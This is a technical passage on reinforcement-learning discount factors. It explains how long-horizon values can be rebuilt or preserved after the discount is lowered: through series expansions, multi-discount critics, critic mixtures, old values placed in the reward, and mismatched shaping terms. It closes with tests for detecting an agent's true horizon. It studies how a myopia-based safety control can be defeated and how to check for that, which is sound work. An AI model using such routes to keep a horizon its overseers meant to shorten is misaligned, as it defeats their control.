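The first term is the short-horizon value itself. The second is what a state would be worth at γ if each step paid (γ′ − γ) times the short-horizon value of the next state. Each later term is built from the previous one in the same way. If the agent stops after the term k = K, the error is at most

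((γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ))^(K+1) R_max/(1 − γ′)

When every step gives a reward of 1 and the discounts are 0.9 and 0.99, the terms are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and they add up to 100. The bound is exact in this case. The first two terms add up to only 19, and it takes 44 to come within 1 of the correct value.

The agent can estimate these terms from its own experience. To estimate term k, it jumps ahead k times along a recorded trajectory. Each jump covers a random number of steps, averaging 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps at γ = 0.9. The agent then takes the short-horizon value of the state where it lands and multiplies it by ((γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ))^k.

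More terms reduce the error from stopping early but can add noise. Tang and colleagues used values at γ = 0.2 to estimate values at 0.8 in a random problem with ten states. When they calculated the terms exactly, the error fell exponentially as they added more. When they estimated the terms from ten trajectories, the error fell at first and then rose a little. On simulated robots, they mixed a small amount of the first correction into PPO's estimates at 0.99, which generally improved its scores. Raising PPO's discount to 0.999 instead generally made them worse.

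The expansion doesn't work for a large drop in the discount factor. From 0.99 to 0.9, its terms in the constant-reward example are 100, −900, 8,100 and so on, so the sum diverges. When the discount factor is lowered, the expansion is guaranteed to converge only if the effective horizon shrinks by less than half.

Deleting a long-horizon critic removes its values but not the information needed to rebuild them. An agent with accurate values at a discount factor of 0.9 and a store of trajectories can still estimate values at 0.99, although the estimates may be noisy.

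### One network for every discount

Instead of adding a head for each discount, a designer can give one network the discount as an input. Xu and colleagues' agents did this, but they learned only about the discount currently in use, so a sudden drop would require the critic to extrapolate. The networks of Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019), in *Gamma-Nets*, train on many discounts at every step. For each discount γ_k in the set, the TD error is

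δ_k = r + γ_k V(s′, γ_k) − V(s, γ_k)

and the update adds up the contributions from all of them. A switch from 0.99 to 0.9 then only changes an input, to a value the network has already trained on.

The choice of training discounts matters because picking them evenly between 0 and 1 would give 90% of them a horizon shorter than ten steps. In their Atari experiments, Sherstan and colleagues used eight discounts per update. Two were always 0 and 0.99, three came from an even spread over γ, and three from an even spread over the effective horizon.

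Long-horizon values are also usually larger, so their errors can dominate training. Sherstan and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss for each discount by 1 − γ_k. This factor comes from writing the value V as a scaled value, (1 − γ)V, divided by 1 − γ. In the constant-reward example, the scaled value is 1 at every discount, so a critic that stored it would have nothing to relearn after a switch. Scaling the loss clearly helped in Centipede, but in most of the other games it improved short-horizon estimates and made longer-horizon ones worse.

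The shared networks were almost as accurate as separate networks trained for one discount each. In a test with a robot arm and a linear critic, the shared version had a lower total error at a discount of 0.9 (1,025 against 1,124) and a slightly higher one at 0.99 (273 against 253). On Atari, for discounts between those used to train the separate networks, interpolating between the two nearest networks worked better than using the shared one.

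In all of these tests, Sherstan and colleagues predicted the results of a fixed policy. They did not use the predictions to choose actions, so the tests don't show how well an agent would behave after a switch.

### Choosing which horizon to act on

Agent57, which Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, learns a family of 32 policies, each with its own discount and strength of exploration bonus. The values for each policy bootstrap at that policy's discount. A bandit algorithm picks a policy, and with it a discount, for each episode based on recent scores, balancing trying different options against repeating the ones that have done well. Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It combined several new techniques, so this result can't be attributed to the choice of discounts alone.

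Samiei and colleagues mix horizons within a single decision. Their agent has ten table-based critics with discounts from 0.5 to 1, and each learns from the target

r + γᵢ Σ π(a′|s′) Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where the sum averages over the actions a′ that the current policy π might take next. A small gating network gives each critic a weight wᵢ(s) that depends on the state. The agent then acts on the weighted average of the critics' values:

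Q_mix(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(s) Qᵢ(s, a)

The agent trained on three tasks in succession, for 4,000 episodes each, with ten seeds. It had to gather 40 scattered items, then reach a goal while avoiding lava, and finally reach a jackpot before it disappeared and also collect small rewards in four rooms.

| Task | Discounts that worked best on their own | Discounts to which the mixture gave most weight |
|---|---|---|
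| Gathering items | 0.5 to 0.969 | The same range |
| Reaching a goal | 0.875 to 0.998 | The same range, except on seeds 5 and 18 |
| Four rooms | 0.984 and 0.992, with 0.969 slightly behind | 0.992 on two seeds, 0.984 on one, 0.969 on one, and worse discounts on five |

The counts for the last task add up to nine, so the paper leaves one seed unexplained. The mixture clearly shifted towards longer horizons when the second task needed them, but in the last task its choices were bad at least as often as they were good. The agent still reached the jackpot on every seed, and its total reward was between 36 and 40 out of 40. It collected the small rewards afterwards less reliably.

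At the start of each task, Samiei and colleagues also reset the learning rate and made the agent return to fully random actions. These resets would help any agent replace outdated values, so the results don't isolate the benefit of having several critics.

The gating network may be partly responsible for the bad choices. It is trained to reduce the undiscounted TD error of the mixed values. The argument that this finds the best horizon assumes that the best critic has the smallest such error, which needn't be true. For a critic with correct values, the error is (1 − γ) times the expected value of the next state. If a single reward of 1 is ten steps away, the error is 0.039 at γ = 0.9, 0.009 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.5. The critic at γ = 0.5 therefore scores best, even though it gives the distant reward almost no value.

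While the agent acts on a short horizon, its long-horizon critics remain in place and keep learning. Giving them even a little weight can change what the agent does. For example, the agent that earns 1 per step and can stop for a final reward of 15 should stop at γ = 0.9. If the critic for 0.99 has 6% of the weight and the critic for 0.9 has the rest, the weighted value of carrying on is 15.4, so the agent never stops.

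The values that unused critics retain depend on their training targets. Samiei and colleagues' critics all evaluate the agent's current policy, so after a long period of short-horizon behaviour, the critic with a discount factor of 0.99 estimates the long-term value of short-sighted behaviour. A Q-learning head that uses the maximum of its own action values in its target instead keeps estimating the value of the best long-horizon policy, and the agent could return to that policy as soon as it switched heads.

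### Old values in the reward

Even an agent with one critic and one low discount can keep its old horizon, if the old values are part of its reward. Suppose a designer lowers the discount from γ_old to γ_new but changes the reward to

r̃ = r + (γ_old − γ_new) P V_old

The extra term is a fraction of the old value of the next state. To find where training leads, apply one backup at γ_new to V_old:

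r̃ + γ_new P V_old = r + (γ_old − γ_new) P V_old + γ_new P V_old

The two terms with γ_new cancel, which leaves

r + γ_old P V_old = V_old

The last step uses the Bellman equation at γ_old and shows that the backup leaves V_old unchanged. Because backups at γ_new are a contraction, V_old is the only fixed point, and the estimates converge to it from any starting values. The value of the extra reward equals the gap between the old and new values, as the gap identity implies.

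If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the new reward is 1 + 0.09 × 100 = 10. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 per step is worth 100, the same as before. This table compares the two places where old values can be:

| Sweeps at γ = 0.9 | Estimate starts at the old value, ordinary reward | Estimate starts at zero, old values in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 41.4 | 65.1 |
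| 43 | 11.0 | 98.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100.0 |

Contraction makes old values in the starting estimate fade. But when the old values are part of the reward, the same contraction brings the estimate back to 100, even after a complete reset. Longer returns don't prevent this, because they add up rewards that already include the old values.

The proof also works for an agent that chooses its actions, provided V_old holds the optimal values at γ_old and the extra reward for each action depends on the state that action leads to. Every action then has the same value as at γ_old, so the best actions are the same too.

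This is true even at γ_new = 0, where the agent considers only its next reward. In the trap-jackpot fork, the old values, learned at γ = 0.9, make the reward for turning towards the jackpot 0.9 × 145.8 = 131.2, compared with 10 for the other branch, so the agent heads for the jackpot even though it is four steps beyond the fork.

### Why designers do this deliberately

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of reward to speed up learning. They start with a rough guess h(s) at each state's long-term value, which they call a heuristic. The agent trains at a lower discount with the reward

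r + (γ_old − γ_new) h(s′)

where γ_old is the discount of the original task. The discount then rises back to γ_old during training, which gradually removes the heuristic from the reward.

If h equals the best values at γ_old, the agent loses nothing by training at a lower discount. If h is wrong, the agent may settle on a worse policy. Adding the same constant to h everywhere makes no difference. If the remaining error is at most ε, Cheng and colleagues prove that the loss it causes is at most

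((1 − γ_new)/(1 − γ_old))² ε

which is 100ε when the discounts are 0.99 and 0.9. This is a worst case, and how h ranks the states matters more than its exact size.

They illustrate this with a chain of ten states, where the best policy at γ = 0.9 is always to move right. At half that discount, an agent without a heuristic learned a short-sighted policy. When they used that policy's long-term values as the heuristic, an agent trained at the lower discount still failed to find the best policy, so values placed in the reward can preserve a short-sighted policy as well as a far-sighted one. The values of a random policy worked much better because they ranked the states in roughly the right order, even though that policy earned less from the starting state.

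Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, using SAC and 30 seeds. For four of the tasks, they estimated the heuristic from the returns of earlier policies. The method learned faster than SAC alone, though the gain was small on one task and the final policy may have been worse on another. Lowering the discount without a heuristic did not improve on SAC with the same pretrained policy, so the method's additional gain came from the values in the reward.

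On the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot must hop forwards, the best setting multiplied the discount by about 0.95 for nearly all of training. If the original discount was 0.99, this would shorten the effective horizon from 100 steps to 17. The agent still learned to earn a good total reward over a whole episode.

Tessler and Mannor have a similar aim but learn the new reward. They use the same construction as the proof above to show that a suitable reward exists for any pair of discounts. In practice they don't know V_old, so they train a reward model on pairs of recorded trajectory segments. The model learns rewards whose discounted sum is higher for the segment that earned more undiscounted reward.

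In a small grid world, each step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle on the way to the goal, where it gives −0.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, an ordinary agent stays in the puddle and gets a total reward of −11, when the best possible is −6.5. With a reward calculated from the proof's formula for such a discount factor, even an agent with γ = 0 would take the shortest route to the goal. On Hopper, the learned reward raised average performance at every discount factor up to and including 0.99, where it rose from about 3,200 to 3,400. Results varied more between seeds at lower discount factors, where a good reward is harder to learn.

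Dividing the reward at step t by γ^t also cancels the discount exactly, without putting any values in the reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 50 becomes 194. Tessler and Mannor use this to prove that for any discount factor above 0, there is a reward whose discounted sum ranks all trajectories of limited length by their original undiscounted total.

They also prove that this is impossible at γ = 0, because two trajectories that begin with the same step then get the same score, however different their later rewards are. The fork example is consistent with this proof because the agent there has to choose the best action at each state, which is easier than ranking every complete trajectory correctly.

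### Shaping rewards and starting values

Designers often add rewards for progress towards a goal, which is called reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, they choose a potential Φ(s) for each state and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each reward. Over a trajectory, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is best. V_old is a natural potential for an agent that has already been trained, because it is high in states that led to a lot of reward.

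Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect as different starting values. The proof compares a Q-learning agent that gets the shaping rewards with one that instead starts with each Q-value higher by Φ(s). Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action at s′, it comes out of the maximum in the learning target. The two agents therefore have identical TD errors and make identical updates, so their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s).

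The proof requires that

- both agents store their Q-values in a table and learn from the same experiences in the same order
- both use the same step size
- the discount in the shaping term is the discount in the updates.

To behave identically as well, the agents must choose actions based on the differences between Q-values, as most do. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls these conditions "unrealistically strict". With a linear critic, the equivalence still holds if the features can represent Φ exactly, but a deep network changes its features as it learns, so the two agents can diverge.

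The equivalence also means that shaping doesn't remove the usual problems with starting values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that even when the potential is the best possible value function, learning speed depends on the initial Q-values. In Cheng and colleagues' robot experiments, SAC performed worse with potential-based shaping than with the original reward, partly because shaping changed the scale of the values.

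The condition about the discount is especially important when γ changes. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the γ in the shaping term must match the one in the agent's update rule. Suppose the potential is V_old and a designer lowers the discount in the updates but forgets to change it in the shaping term. The shaping reward is then

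γ_old V_old(s′) − V_old(s) = [γ_new V_old(s′) − V_old(s)] + (γ_old − γ_new) V_old(s′)

The part in square brackets is correct shaping at γ_new, which is equivalent to starting from V_old, and its effect fades. The rest is the extra reward from the proof, whose effect persists. Cheng and colleagues derive the same relationship between their method and shaping.

The agent that can stop for a final reward of 15 shows the difference. Its potential is 100, the value of carrying on at γ = 0.99, and the potential after the episode ends is zero. Stopping therefore gives 15 − 100 = −85 in either case. These are the values it learns at γ = 0.9:

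| Discount in the shaping term | Shaping reward per step | Value of carrying on | Value of stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 | −90 | −85 | Stop |
| 0.99 | −1 | 0 | −85 | Carry on |

The agent makes the right choice for its new horizon when the shaping term uses the new discount. If the shaping term keeps the old discount, the agent continues forever, even though every update uses γ = 0.9 and its value estimates are exactly right for the reward it receives.

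### Checking how far ahead an agent looks

A low discount factor alone doesn't show that an agent's behaviour is short-sighted, because an early reward can include an estimate of much later outcomes. Anyone who lowers γ for safety also has to check how the reward is calculated and whether the agent can act on critics that use other discount factors.

Comparing the critic with observed returns computed from the altered reward won't reveal the problem. In the constant-reward example, those returns would average 100 at γ = 0.9, which matches the critic. The comparison has to use the original rewards, whose return at γ = 0.9 is only 10.

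A test of behaviour, such as a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after 20 steps, is more direct. If an agent at γ = 0.9 has learned both options thoroughly and still waits for the larger reward, something other than its discount is extending its horizon. The test must use situations the old values cover, because a critic that never learned about the delayed reward would add no value for it.

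Changing the distant outcome can help show why an agent chooses the branch that leads to it. If someone removes the jackpot from the fork, an ordinary agent at γ = 0.9 eventually learns that the branch is worthless and takes the 10 instead. An agent at γ = 0 with fixed old values in its reward still receives 131.2 for turning towards where the jackpot used to be, so it keeps going there however long it trains.
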